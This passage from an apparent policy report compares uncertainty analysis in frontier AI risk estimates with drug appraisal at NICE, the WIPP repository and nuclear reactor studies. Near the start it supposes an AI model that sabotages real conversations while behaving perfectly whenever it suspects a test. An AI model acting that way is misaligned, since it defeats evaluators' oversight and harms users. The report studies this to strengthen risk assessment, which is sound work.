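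The shape of the curve matters most for very long tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) describes METR's logistic curve as a convenient choice and finds that an exponential curve gives similar rankings and broadly similar horizons on a set of mathematical problems. But curves that are close in the middle can differ widely at the ends. Suppose an AI model has a four-hour horizon and succeeds on about 80% of one-hour tasks. A logistic curve through those points gives a 9% chance of success on a 40-hour task. An exponential curve with the same horizon gives 84% at one hour, which would be hard to tell apart from 80% in a test, but only 0.1% at 40 hours. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts at a 40-hour task would succeed about 90 times under the first curve and about once under the second.

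Rare behaviour poses another extrapolation problem. Suppose a developer checks 10,000 test conversations and finds no case of its AI model sabotaging a user's work. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate of sabotage is 0.03%. If the model then has 100 million conversations a day, that bound is consistent with anything from zero to 30,000 cases of sabotage a day.

As with the safeguard trials, the bound also assumes that the test resembles real use. That assumption is false if the AI model behaves differently when it recognises a test. If an AI model sabotaged 1% of real conversations but behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test, it could cause a million cases of sabotage a day.

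### Which links rest on data?

The published risk models have the most data on how much harm attacks already cause and on how AI models perform in tests. They rely mostly on judgement for the steps that link the two.

| Link in the risk model | Main data | What experts have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harm without AI | Crime surveys, incident reports, past epidemics | Which sources to trust when they disagree |
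| What the AI model can do | Benchmarks, time horizons, laboratory trials | Whether the tests show its full ability |
| How much that ability helps an attacker | A few trials with volunteers | Almost everything about real attacks |
| How many people try | A small number of known cases | How many cases are unknown, and whether AI attracts more people |
| Whether safeguards stop them | Attempts by testers to get past them | Whether real attackers would do better |
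| Harm from a successful attack | Recovery costs, deaths in past epidemics | How likely the extreme cases are |
| Scenarios missing from the risk model | None | Everything |

None of these risk models covers misalignment, the subject of Anthropic's August rating. A misalignment model would be based on even less data, because there are no crime statistics or past epidemics to provide a baseline.

Better tests would reduce the uncertainty in damage estimates, but by less than developers might hope. Even if researchers knew the exact chance that an attack succeeds with AI, the 90% range for yearly damage in SaferAI's ransomware model would still span a factor of about 50, assuming the remaining inputs are independent and roughly lognormal. That range comes from uncertainty about how many gangs there are, how often they attack and what each attack costs.

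## What happened when drug appraisal in England required probabilistic analysis?

In 2004, the body that decides which treatments England's National Health Service (NHS) must fund began requiring analysts to propagate the uncertainty in their inputs. Within a few years, most of the independent analyses it commissioned did so. But an audit found that the analysts rarely justified the probability distributions they used, and that the published reasons for decisions relied mainly on simpler calculations.

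### How NICE judges a treatment

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) compares a new treatment's extra cost with its extra benefit. It measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which combine length and quality of life. One QALY is a year in full health. If a drug costs £12,000 more per patient than current treatment and adds half a QALY, it costs £24,000 per extra QALY.

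NICE compares this figure with a range of acceptable costs. In April, following a government decision, it raised the range from £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY to £25,000 to £35,000 (NICE, 2026). The NHS has a fixed budget, so paying for one treatment displaces others, and the range is meant to reflect what the money could achieve elsewhere. When NICE recommends a treatment, the NHS normally has three months to make it available. NICE recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates, about 70 a year, and expects the higher range to add three to five a year.

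Drug appraisal suits uncertainty propagation well. NICE has an agreed measure of benefit, a published range to compare it with, and clinical trials that supply many of the inputs. Frontier AI has no agreed threshold and very few trials, so any difficulties analysts had in drug appraisal are likely to be worse for AI developers.

### The requirement and its revisions

In the early 1990s, many health economists did little or no sensitivity analysis. *Handling Uncertainty* (Briggs, 1995) cited a review that found it in only 16% of economic analyses run alongside randomised trials. Another review found it in 79% of cost-utility analyses, the type that NICE uses, but judged just over half of those analyses limited in scope. NICE published its first methods guidance in 2001, according to *Nice Guidelines For Economic Evaluation* (Sculpher, Claxton and colleagues, 2004).

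NICE's *Guide to the Methods of Technology Appraisal* (2004) introduced the requirement. Every cost-effectiveness model submitted to NICE, including those from drug companies, had to include probabilistic sensitivity analysis (PSA), the health economists' term for propagating parameter uncertainty by Monte Carlo simulation. The analysis had to cover the imprecision in "all input variables" and show how uncertain the decision was.

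In 2008, NICE softened its wording on probabilistic sensitivity analysis (PSA) from "should be used", the 2004 version, to "is preferred" (both quoted by Andronis and colleagues). The 2008 guide did include instructions on how to do PSA well. Analysts were to justify their distributions, consider the evidence on correlations and, where they lacked data, consider formal expert elicitation.

NICE kept the word "preferred" in its *Guide to the methods of technology appraisal 2013*. It asked analysts to report the probability that a treatment was cost-effective at £20,000 and £30,000 per QALY, and the probability that it was not. Analysts had to justify choosing a type of model that made probabilistic sensitivity analysis (PSA) difficult.

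The current manual, NICE (2022), last updated in March 2026, is stricter. The committee that makes the recommendation should take its preferred estimate from a probabilistic analysis whenever possible, unless the model is linear. Anyone who submits only a deterministic result has to justify doing so. Analysts should generally also run a probabilistic analysis for each alternative scenario, such as a different assumption about how long a drug keeps working. The requirements are lighter when a treatment is about as effective as existing ones and the only question is whether it costs less.

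In 2008, NICE pointed analysts to value-of-information methods. These are useful, but NICE left them out of the sections on uncertainty in its 2013 guide and current manual.

NICE expects analysts to propagate uncertainty to the conclusion, but its committee has no fixed decision rule or precise cut-off. Below £25,000 per QALY, the committee normally bases its decision on the cost-effectiveness estimate. Above that, it must explicitly consider how certain the estimate is, and above £35,000 it needs an increasingly strong case. It wants more certainty when a treatment would have a large effect on NHS resources, and it may accept less for rare diseases, children and complex new technologies, because good evidence is harder to produce. If the evidence on a medicine is too uncertain, the committee can recommend a period of "managed access", in which some patients receive it while researchers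 collect more data. An AI regulator could adopt similar rules, such as requiring more certainty for a public release than for a small trial.

### The case for making it compulsory

In *Probabilistic sensitivity analysis for NICE technology assessment*, Claxton, Sculpher, McCabe and colleagues (2005) defended the 2004 requirement by asking what analysis NICE's decisions need. Griffin and colleagues say the decisions need the expected net benefit of each treatment and a measure of how uncertain the decision is. A single calculation with best guesses may get the expected net benefit wrong and doesn't measure the uncertainty.

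Some critics preferred deterministic analysis because it is simpler. Claxton and colleagues replied that it can't show how uncertain a decision is, and that with many inputs it can take longer than probabilistic analysis. Twenty inputs, each set to a low or a high value, give about a million combinations, and a table of all the results still wouldn't show how likely any of them was. A best-case and worst-case analysis needs only two calculations, but when inputs are correlated in complicated ways, it may be impossible to say which set of values is the worst case.

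Another objection was that PSA is sometimes unnecessary. Andronis and colleagues quote a 2004 article, co-written by two of them, which argues that if a sound model gives the same recommendation even when its inputs change drastically, the decision is safe without PSA. EPA gives similar advice about screening calculations. Such an exemption would help AI developers whose systems are clearly safe, but not those whose estimates range from negligible to catastrophic.

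Claxton and colleagues acknowledged that critics had also raised concerns about the choice of distributions and the common assumption that inputs are independent. Deterministic analysis has the same problems, but they are less visible. Analysts still have to choose a range for each input, and changing one input at a time ignores any correlation between inputs.

The most practical objection was computing time. Many of the models NICE receives follow a whole group of patients through the stages of a disease, which takes little computing, but others simulate patients one at a time. If a stable average requires 10,000 simulated patients, a PSA with 1,000 sets of inputs requires 10 million.

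Griffin and colleagues reviewed NICE appraisals published up to January 2005. Analysts had run a probabilistic sensitivity analysis for only one of the six models that simulated individual patients, compared with 16 of the 24 that followed a group. When they left it out, they usually didn't explain why. Griffin and colleagues argued that analysts usually didn't need to simulate individuals, because faster models can also handle patients who switch treatments or whose future health depends on their medical history.

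### A probability for every threshold

The standard output of a PSA in drug appraisal is the cost-effectiveness acceptability curve, which shows the probability that a treatment is cost-effective at each possible threshold. To draw it, the analyst first calculates the treatment's net benefit in every run of the simulation:

net benefit = threshold × extra QALYs − extra cost

The height of the curve is the share of runs in which the net benefit is positive. Suppose the average extra benefit of the invented drug above is 0.5 QALYs, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and its average extra cost is £12,000, with a standard deviation of £3,000. If both follow bell curves and are independent, the results are:

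| Threshold per QALY | Average net benefit per patient | Probability that the drug is cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| £15,000 | −£4,500 | 14% |
| £20,000 | −£2,000 | 34% |
| £25,000 | £500 | 53% |
| £30,000 | £3,000 | 67% |
| £35,000 | £5,500 | 76% |
| £50,000 | £13,000 | 89% |

At a threshold of £25,000, the drug is worth funding on average, but there is a 47% chance that funding it is a mistake. The table also separates the evidence from the value judgement. When NICE raised its threshold range, the chance that a drug like this one was cost-effective rose from 34–67% to 53–76%, although the evidence about the drug had not changed.

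An AI developer could publish a similar curve, showing the probability that expected harm is below each possible limit. Readers could then apply the limit they think is right. Such a curve would be especially useful under laws like California's SB 53, which set no maximum probability.

The curve shows how likely a decision is to be wrong, but not how much harm a wrong decision would do. This can be misleading when there are several options, because one treatment may be slightly better in most runs and much worse in the rest. It would be the most likely to be the best choice without having the highest average net benefit. NICE therefore also asks analysts to show, at each threshold, the probability that the treatment with the highest average net benefit is cost-effective.

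### What an audit of 15 appraisals found

Andronis and colleagues examined the 15 most recent reports that university teams had written for NICE's multiple technology appraisals, which usually compare several treatments for the same condition. The topics ranged from Alzheimer's drugs to surgery for haemorrhoids.

| What the report included | Reports out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Deterministic sensitivity analysis | 15 |
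| PSA | 13 |
| Acceptability curve | 12 |
| Value-of-information analysis | 2 |
| Clear explanation of why the team chose its distributions | 1 |
| Correlations between inputs | 1 |

Most teams met the basic requirement to run a PSA. The share was 87%, compared with 57% (17 of 30 models) in Griffin and colleagues' earlier sample. That suggests the requirement worked, although both samples are small and PSA was already common before NICE required it. One of the two exceptions was a rheumatoid arthritis model that simulated individual patients, the type for which Griffin and colleagues had found PSA least common. The other was a report on inhaled insulin, for which the university team used the manufacturer's model instead of building its own.

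The quality of the PSAs was much less consistent. Teams used ten different types of distribution for inputs describing how patients' health changed over time. Some variety is reasonable, because these inputs include both probabilities and lengths of time, but only one report, on brain tumours, clearly explained its choices. Four reports modelled costs with normal distributions, which allow negative values. Andronis and colleagues thought that the choice of distribution probably made no material difference in many cases, but called for research to find out.

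Only the report on ezetimibe, a cholesterol drug, accounted for correlations. The effect of leaving them out depends on the model. In the invented drug example, extra cost and extra benefit could be positively correlated if patients who live longer also take the drug for longer. A correlation of 0.5 would raise the probability of being cost-effective at £35,000 from 76% to 82%, while a correlation of −0.5 would lower it to 73%.

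These changes are modest. In the earlier catastrophe example, where the inputs were much more uncertain, the same correlation raised the 95th percentile more than fivefold. AI developers who copied the usual practice in drug appraisal could therefore make a much larger error.

The deterministic analyses were no better justified. For costs, eight reports included ranges with no clear basis, and seven changed inputs by arbitrary percentages. Poor justification was therefore a broader problem with how teams chose and reported inputs, and going back to simpler methods would not have solved it.

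The audit also shows that it is easier to check whether a simulation was run than whether it was done well. An outsider can easily see whether a report contains an acceptability curve, but cannot judge whether the curve is right without the reasons for each distribution and correlation. A rule for AI developers would therefore have to require those reasons explicitly.

### How NICE's committee used the results

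Andronis and colleagues also read the section of each of the 15 guidance documents that explained how the committee had weighed the evidence. Committees often mentioned uncertainty, but only two documents gave a range for the cost per QALY in this section, and both ranges came from deterministic analyses. One of them, in the Alzheimer's appraisal, was £31,000 to £43,000. Whenever a committee explicitly cited a sensitivity analysis, the analysis was deterministic.

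One reason is that deterministic analysis helped the committee find groups of patients for whom a treatment was better value. Most people with diabetes gained too little from inhaled insulin to justify its cost. But the analysis showed that it would cost less than £25,000 per QALY if it improved a patient's quality of life by 0.04 on a scale where 1 is full health. The committee thought this was likely for people with a severe fear of injections, and concluded that the treatment could be cost-effective for them. A PSA for the average patient would not have shown this. An AI developer could similarly use deterministic analysis to work out which users or uses carry an acceptable risk.

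In another case, the committee treated two groups of patients alike because the estimates for them were uncertain. Temozolomide, a brain tumour drug, appeared to be much better value for fully active patients than for those with slightly restricted activity. But the confidence intervals for the drug's effect in the two groups overlapped, and the university team expected the intervals for cost per QALY to overlap too. With only the point estimates, the committee might have refused the drug to one group because of a difference that could have been due to chance.

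Andronis and colleagues studied committee members' own views using an earlier project's interviews with 28 of them. Only 11 said anything relevant about uncertainty, including all six methodologists, such as health economists and statisticians, but only three of the 13 doctors.

Several of these members strongly supported PSA because it meant they didn't have to rely on a point estimate. But some worried that it understated uncertainty, because analysts gave distributions to only some of the inputs or made the ranges too narrow. One member gave the example of a drug that took six hours to infuse. Hospitals might have had to build new facilities to give it to many more patients, and the cost range didn't reflect that.

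Members also found the results hard to use. One said, "I don't think anybody quite knows how to handle cost-effectiveness acceptability curves." Some didn't understand the curves. Others did, but didn't know what probability was high enough, because NICE had set no cut-off. AI companies' boards would probably have the same difficulty with an exceedance probability unless somebody decided in advance how it should affect the decision.

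### Did uncertainty lead to refusals?

Andronis and colleagues found signs that the committee was more likely to refuse a treatment when the evidence was very uncertain. In two of the 15 appraisals, it gave uncertainty as a reason for refusing a particular use of a drug. Some interviewed members also thought greater uncertainty should count against a treatment. One compared a treatment estimated at £28,000 per QALY, but which could cost anywhere from £12,000 to £60,000, with another estimated at £31,000 that was almost certainly between £28,000 and £33,000. The member thought the second might be the safer choice, even though it was worse value on average.

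Two cases are weak evidence of a general pattern, especially because uncertain treatments may also look like poor value on average. Separating the effect of uncertainty from that of poor average value would require a statistical comparison of many decisions.

Some health economists argue that NICE should fund any treatment whose average cost per QALY is below the threshold, however uncertain the estimate. Andronis and colleagues accept this when more research is impossible or would cost more than it is worth. Otherwise, they see a strong case for limiting the treatment to research at first, because approval is hard to reverse and patients who can get a treatment routinely may not join the trials that would resolve the uncertainty.

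The first of these reasons applies at least as strongly to AI. Once a model's weights (the numbers that define it) are public, its developer can't withdraw it. The developer can still withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but customers may depend on it by then.

### Limits of the audit

The audit by Andronis and colleagues covered only reports by university teams, which had no product to sell. It did not cover the analyses that drug companies submit for single technology appraisals, now NICE's most common type. Companies have more reason to choose favourable inputs, so the 15 reports may show better practice than NICE usually sees. AI developers write their own risk reports, so they are more like the companies in this respect.

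The evidence about the committee is weaker than the evidence about the reports. The interviews took place in 2003 and 2004, mostly before NICE required PSA, so members may have become more comfortable with it since. The interviewers asked about economic analysis in general, which could explain why so few members brought up uncertainty. NICE staff drafted the guidance documents, so the published reasons could omit a PSA that the committee had discussed at length.

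The university teams also wrote their reports before the 2008 guide introduced its instructions on distributions and correlations, so the audit covers only the first few years of the requirement. It can't show whether those instructions, or the stricter manual now in force, improved the analyses. Auditors would have to check recent company submissions against the same list to find out.

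## What have nuclear and environmental regulators required?

Drug appraisers can usually consult a clinical trial, but regulators of nuclear power and waste have had to judge the risk of disasters that had hardly ever happened. An AI regulator's position is closer to that of the nuclear regulators. The US government requires uncertainty propagation for one nuclear waste repository and makes the result binding. For reactors, fifteen years passed between a study with badly understated error bounds and one that propagated most of its uncertainty.

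### A probability limit for 10,000 years

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico is an underground repository for waste containing plutonium and other elements heavier than uranium. The US Department of Energy runs it and has to show EPA that it will contain the waste. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Containment requirements*, the total release over the 10,000 years after disposal must have:

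- less than a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding the release limit
- less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding ten times the limit

According to FindLaw's copy of the rule, the Department needs only a "reasonable expectation" of meeting these requirements, not complete assurance, because substantial uncertainty is inevitable over such a long period.

The Department of Energy's *Compliance Recertification Application 2014* (2014) reproduces a second rule, which requires the Department to document a probability distribution for every uncertain input, sample from the full range of each one, and display all the results. The Department must also show with 95% statistical confidence that the average result meets both requirements.

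EPA's guidance, in CustomsMobile's copy, lets the Department ignore events with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in 10,000 years. But the Department can't assume that people will leave the site alone. EPA's certification notice (Federal Register, 1998) covers oil and gas drilling, potash mining and the injection of fluids nearby. The contents of EPA's earlier notice (Federal Register, 1997) list separate criteria for drilling and for assumptions about the future. An AI regulator could set criteria for inputs that no developer can measure, such as how many people will attempt an attack.

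### How the Department ran the simulation

In its original application, the Department assigned distributions to 57 inputs. It used Latin hypercube sampling, a form of Monte Carlo simulation, to divide each distribution into 100 equally likely bands and draw one value from each. This method covers the whole range with fewer runs than ordinary random sampling. The Department ran the procedure three times to get 300 sets of inputs.

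For each of the 300 sets of inputs, it simulated 10,000 possible futures and drew a curve showing the probability of exceeding each size of release. Each curve shows the effect of chance events, such as somebody drilling into the waste, and the spread between the curves shows the effect of uncertainty about the inputs.

The number 300 comes from the rule, which requires the Department to run enough sets of inputs to be 95% sure that its highest curve is above the 99th percentile of all possible curves. The chance that n independent curves all miss the top 1% is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 298. This is the rule of three, solved for the number of runs. An AI regulator could set a minimum number of runs in the same way.

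### What EPA found when it checked

EPA found inconsistencies in some of the first calculation's input values and distributions, so it ordered a new calculation and based its 1998 certification on that one. The Department applied for recertification in 2004, 2009 and 2014. The table gives the average results as multiples of the release limit.

| Calculation | Release with a 1 in 10 chance of being exceeded | Release with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exceeded |
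|---|---|---|
| Used for the 1998 certification | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 2004 application | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| 2004, recalculated | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| 2009 application | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| 2009, recalculated | 0.09 | 1.10 |
| 2014 application | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Maximum allowed | 1 | 10 |

The 2004 application contained basic errors. The Department had loaded the wrong files for two of its three sets of runs, so it reused some input values instead of drawing new ones. It had also omitted a step from the calculation of one type of release, and had run one part of the model with only 50 sets of inputs. EPA required it to fix the sampling and run the full number. The corrections, along with some updated inputs, changed the results by less than a fifth, but nobody could have known that without rerunning the model. A reviewer can't see errors like these in a final distribution, so a reviewer of an AI developer's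 simulation would need the code and input files as well as the results.

WIPP passed easily every time. In the calculation behind the 1998 certification, the average chance of exceeding the release limit was below 1 in 1,000, while the rule allows 1 in 10. With a margin that large, moderate mistakes in the inputs don't affect the decision. AI developers would rarely have such a large margin, judging by the 200-fold ranges in SaferAI's ransomware model.

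### What the 95% confidence means

To meet the 95% confidence requirement, the Department compares the averages of its three sets of 100 runs. The resulting confidence interval measures only the error from using a limited number of runs, so adding runs would narrow it even if every input distribution were wrong.

In the 1998 figures, the 95% interval for the release with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exceeded was 0.28 to 0.44. The recalculation for 2009 put the same quantity at 1.10, partly because of changes in the waste inventory, which the original interval was never meant to cover. If an AI rule required "95% confidence" without defining it, a developer could comply by running its simulation for longer. To prevent this, the rule would have to require a 95% probability that the risk is below the threshold, taking the uncertain inputs into account.

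WIPP's rule is clearer about which figure counts. In the 2009 recalculation, one of the 300 curves showed more than a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding the release limit. EPA concluded that WIPP still complied, because compliance depends on the average of the curves. The Department attributed the high curve to a flaw in the model, which had overestimated how much radioactive brine could reach the surface.

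That curve still had a large effect on the average. At the 1 in 1,000 level, the average release was 1.10, higher than the curves' 90th percentile of 1.00. Because the Department had to display all 300 curves, anyone could see the outlier and ask about it. If the rule had required only the average, the flaw would have been much harder to notice.

### An accident outside the calculation

In February 2014, a waste drum burst underground at WIPP and released radioactive material. The 10,000-year simulation could not have predicted this, because it covers releases after the repository closes. A different part of the rules limits public exposure to radiation while workers are storing and emplacing waste, according to the 1985 Federal Register notice.

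The accident shows that a very thorough analysis can cover only part of what people mean by "safe", though it doesn't show that the long-term estimate was wrong. AI developers have the same problem. If OpenAI had propagated the uncertainty in a risk estimate for its released models, the result would not have covered the Hugging Face incident, which happened during testing. A requirement for AI would have to state whether it covers training, testing and internal use as well as release.

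### The Reactor Safety Study

The US government first estimated the consequences of a major reactor accident in 1957, but nobody then thought it possible to estimate the probability. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the first full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of nuclear power plants, tried to estimate both.

The study used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a problem, such as a broken pipe, and traces what could happen next. A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards to its possible causes. Analysts then combine the probabilities of the individual failures to estimate how often the reactor core would melt.

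They had little choice but to build up the estimate this way, because the largest commercial reactors had run for only about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. By the rule of three, that record shows only that each reactor's yearly probability of a core melt is below about 1%. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, even Stephen Hanauer, an official who supported the project, had wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

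In its press release for the study, NRC mentioned no such doubt and put the yearly chance that a reactor accident would kill somebody living near a plant at one in five billion. After members of Congress and others criticised the study, NRC commissioned an outside review led by the physicist Harold Lewis.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, thought the general method of the Reactor Safety Study was sound. They could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that it had "greatly understated" the error bounds. The study gave its final probability as accurate to within a factor of five. The reviewers considered this range too narrow but did not have time to calculate a better one.

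### How the error bounds became too narrow

The worst example concerned control rods, which shut down a reactor. The study needed the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail, and each rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a trillion attempts (10⁻¹²). If one failure in a hundred had a cause that disabled every rod, the chance would be one in a million (10⁻⁶). The analysts treated these as lower and upper bounds and took the geometric mean:

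√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

The ordinary average of the two bounds is about 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". The lower bound was implausibly low, and nothing suggested that the truth lay midway between the bounds on a logarithmic scale. The formula reduced a million-fold disagreement between two models to a single figure, and the rest of the calculation left out the uncertainty.

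Developers could easily repeat this mistake in AI safety cases. In the earlier cyberattack example, a developer that averaged separate and shared failures of the safeguards into a single failure rate would hide the most important uncertainty in its risk model.

Lewis and colleagues preferred to give only bounds when data were this scarce, and to carry the bounds through the remaining steps to see how they affected the conclusion. The study had not done this consistently. Besides the control rods, it failed to propagate some of the uncertainty about how the containment building might fail and about the biological effects of radiation. It also analysed two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without adding uncertainty for the differences between reactors. One of the two had an automatic pump shutdown that made core melt ten times less likely after a certain type of failure,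 and many of the 98 lacked it.

The choice of distributions mattered less. The analysts had fitted lognormal distributions to nearly everything, including data that did not look lognormal at all, but Lewis and colleagues thought this was unlikely to cause an error of more than a factor of two or three. A reviewer with limited time should therefore probably check how failures depend on each other before questioning the shapes of the distributions.

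The reviewers also accepted expert judgement. Experienced people can estimate some probabilities well, as the betting odds at racetracks show. The reviewers were much more cautious about events that nobody had experienced, such as the failure of a reactor's pressure vessel. Many inputs to an AI risk model also concern events that nobody has experienced.

Defenders of the study also concluded that its error bounds were too narrow, though they disagreed with its critics about whether reactors were safer than it claimed. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, which drew on reviews for the electric power industry, argued that the study's estimate of average risk was most likely 12 times too high, but also found its error bars too small by a factor of 13.

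### A bad total and a good ranking

In January 1979, the NRC announced that it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. Staff could not use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision, but could still use them to compare designs.

Two months later, the accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) recounts that the study had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as significant dangers. Lewis and colleagues had complained months earlier that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect those findings. The study was therefore useful for deciding which dangers to prioritize, even though its estimate of total risk was unreliable. SaferAI's advice to use its cyber model for comparisons and setting priorities is consistent with this experience.

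### Propagating uncertainty for five reactors

*Severe Accident Risks* (NRC, 1990), usually called NUREG-1150, covered five plants. One of its stated aims was to quantify uncertainty, in response to criticism of the NRC's 1975 study. The analysts replaced single best guesses for the most important uncertain inputs with probability distributions, which they propagated by Latin hypercube sampling.

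Many of those distributions had to come from experts. NRC set up seven panels of three to ten people from industry, universities, government and its own contractors. The process had several safeguards against poor judgement:

- Specialists trained the experts in estimating probabilities, with practice questions that had known answers, to reduce overconfidence.
- The experts had between one and four months to study the evidence and do their own calculations.
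- They discussed their methods as a group but kept their probabilities to themselves, because people tend to conform.
- Each expert then gave probabilities in a private interview, usually with one specialist in elicitation and one in the technical subject.

Unlike the Delphi method that SaferAI used, this process kept the disagreements intact, which matters if the final distribution is supposed to reflect them.

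*Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* credits this process with making a comprehensive uncertainty analysis possible. But NRC acknowledged that distributions built from subjective inputs are themselves subjective, and warned that the limited number of samples alone could make the estimated averages wrong by about a factor of two.

NRC also ran out of time to propagate uncertainty about how released radiation would affect people outside the plant, apart from variation in the weather. Lewis and colleagues had identified the health effects of radiation as one of the gaps twelve years earlier. A reader who looked only at the final distribution of deaths would not know that part of the uncertainty was missing.

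Other omissions would be more serious for AI. The NRC said its risk assessments could not measure some factors well, including sabotage, certain kinds of human error and differences in managers' commitment to safety. For an AI developer, deliberate attacks and management decisions are a large part of the risk.

### How small a probability can anyone defend?

Some graphs in NUREG-1150 carry a warning to view estimated risks of one in ten million per reactor-year or less with caution, because events outside the analysis could matter more than those in it. Similarly, the chance that a safety argument is wrong can be greater than the small risk it estimates.

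Buhl and colleagues give the same limit, one in ten million per year, as an illustration for AI catastrophes. Reviewers doubted reactor estimates at that level even though the analysts had decades of engineering data and a mostly fixed physical design. An AI developer that claimed to meet such a limit by calculation alone would not be credible.

Time is another practical obstacle. NRC published the first draft of NUREG-1150 in February 1987 and received about 800 pages of comments. NRC changed the analysis so much that it later told readers to stop using the first draft's results. The final version appeared nearly four years later, in December 1990, and described the plants roughly as they had been in March 1988. Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Developers could reuse a risk model and some expert judgements between reports, but they could not repeat the full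 process for each new AI model.

### How NRC uses the results now

The NRC has used PRA widely since then. In 1988, it asked every licensed nuclear plant to use PRA or another approved method to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and nearly all planned to use PRA. The NRC now combines numerical estimates with qualitative engineering judgement, an approach it calls "risk-informed".

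Its guidance compares the mean estimate of risk with a numerical threshold. In the earlier catastrophe example, the AI model would fail if the mean were compared with the threshold, but would pass if the median were used instead. Using the mean also gives developers a reason to reduce uncertainty, because ruling out the worst cases lowers the mean.

But a mean can reflect only the uncertainty that analysts put into the calculation. NRC therefore asks them to consider three kinds of uncertainty separately:

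| Kind of uncertainty | Question for the analyst | Example from an AI safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | How well do we know the inputs? | How often attackers get past the safeguards |
| Model | Would another reasonable model give a different answer? | Whether safeguards fail separately or all at once |
| Completeness | What has the analysis left out? | A type of attack that nobody has thought of |

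Model and completeness uncertainty are both forms of structural uncertainty. In NUREG-1150, one case of model uncertainty arose when two research groups produced different estimates of how often large earthquakes would strike the plants. NRC considered both methods sound and reported the results for each instead of averaging them, which avoided the mistake in the control rod calculation. An AI developer could do the same when two plausible assumptions lead to different conclusions, and a regulator could then ask whether the system is acceptable under both.

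### A requirement that depends on the stakes

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews major federal regulations of all kinds. Circular A-4, its 2003 guidance to agencies on analysing costs and benefits, calls for a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty when a rule would have economic effects of more than $1 billion a year, and for a less demanding analysis when the effects are smaller.

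OMB (2023) replaced this version in November 2023, after public comment and external peer review. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the replacement began to apply to proposed rules in March 2024, but OMB rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version. Requirements in guidance are easy to update as methods improve, which would be useful for AI, but a new administration can also remove them quickly.

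Circular A-4 sets out how agencies should analyse a rule but does not set a maximum acceptable risk. It is therefore closer to a requirement only to propagate uncertainty than to WIPP's binding limits. Its main attraction for AI is that the developer of a small, clearly harmless model would not have to do the same work as the developer of a frontier model.

A dollar trigger would be hard to apply to AI, however, because somebody has to estimate the stakes before deciding whether a full uncertainty analysis is needed. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, the most likely yearly damage is far below $1 billion but the top of the 90% range is well above it, so a developer could avoid the analysis by reporting only the most likely figure. A trigger based on something easier to measure, such as performance on capability tests, would be harder to avoid.

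## How have regulated firms gamed mandated risk models?

A firm that has to calculate its own risk chooses most of the inputs, so it can follow every rule and still steer the result. Drug companies and banks have worked under such rules for decades. On average, drug companies have reported better value for money than independent analysts found for the same products, and banks have reported less risk than their later losses implied.

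### Ways to comply and still steer the result

The earlier catastrophe example shows how much these choices matter. It gave a 17% chance that the average rate was above the threshold of 0.01 events a year, and a mean of 0.019. A developer could get a better answer, or one that nobody can check, in several ways:

- **Narrow the distributions.** If the developer sets each input's 95th percentile at three times the median instead of ten, the 17% falls to 2% and the mean falls to 0.002.
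- **Leave an input out of the simulation.** Fixing the chance of getting past the safeguards at its best guess lowers the 17% to 12%. The mean falls to 0.007, which is below the threshold.
- **Assume independence.** If errors in the inputs actually have a correlation of 0.5, the correct figure is 25%, so the original 17% was already too low.
- **Select the experts.** In the survey that Righetti used for biological risk, estimates of how many people would attempt an attack differed by a factor of 10,000.
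- **Start from a favourable model.** *Extrapolation beyond the end of trials to estimate long term survival* describes how a NICE committee found four ways of forecasting survival credible for pembrolizumab, a cancer drug. The extra benefit ranged from 0.50 to 1.07 QALYs per patient, so a company could double the benefit by choosing the right one.
- **Make the ranges too wide to refute.** Almost any record is consistent with a forecast of between one catastrophe in a million years and ten a year.

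The rule determines which of these a firm would use. Very wide ranges raise the mean, so they would hurt a developer if the regulator compared the mean with a threshold, as the NRC does. They would help if the developer only had to disclose its uncertainty, or if the regulator looked at the median. At NICE, where uncertainty seems to make refusal more likely, companies have a reason to make their ranges too narrow.

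### Drug companies' estimates for their own products

In *Comparing estimates of cost effectiveness*, Miners, Garau and Fidan (2005) could compare a company's cost per QALY with a university team's in 27 of NICE's first 62 appraisals. With one comparison per appraisal, the company's figure was lower, and so more favourable, in 21 cases, the same in two and higher in four. Across all 54 available comparisons, it was lower in 25, the same in 29 and higher in none. The two counts are hard to reconcile, since the smaller set includes four higher figures, but in both the company's figure was lower more often than it was higher.

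*Comparing Manufacturer Submitted and Pan-Canadian Oncology Drug Review Reanalysed Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratios* reports the same pattern in Canada, where companies' cost-effectiveness ratios for new cancer drugs were consistently below even the low end of the independent reviewers' estimates.

*Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis* (Xie and Zhou, 2022) examined 8,192 published analyses, 30% of them sponsored by industry. Among treatments that cost more and worked better than the alternative, the cost per QALY was 33% lower in sponsored studies, after adjusting for the disease and the study's design. A reduction of that size would bring a treatment from £45,000 per QALY, well above NICE's range, to £30,000, the middle of that range. Sponsored studies had about twice the odds of reporting a result below $50,000 per QALY, and more than three times the odds of reporting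 one below $150,000.

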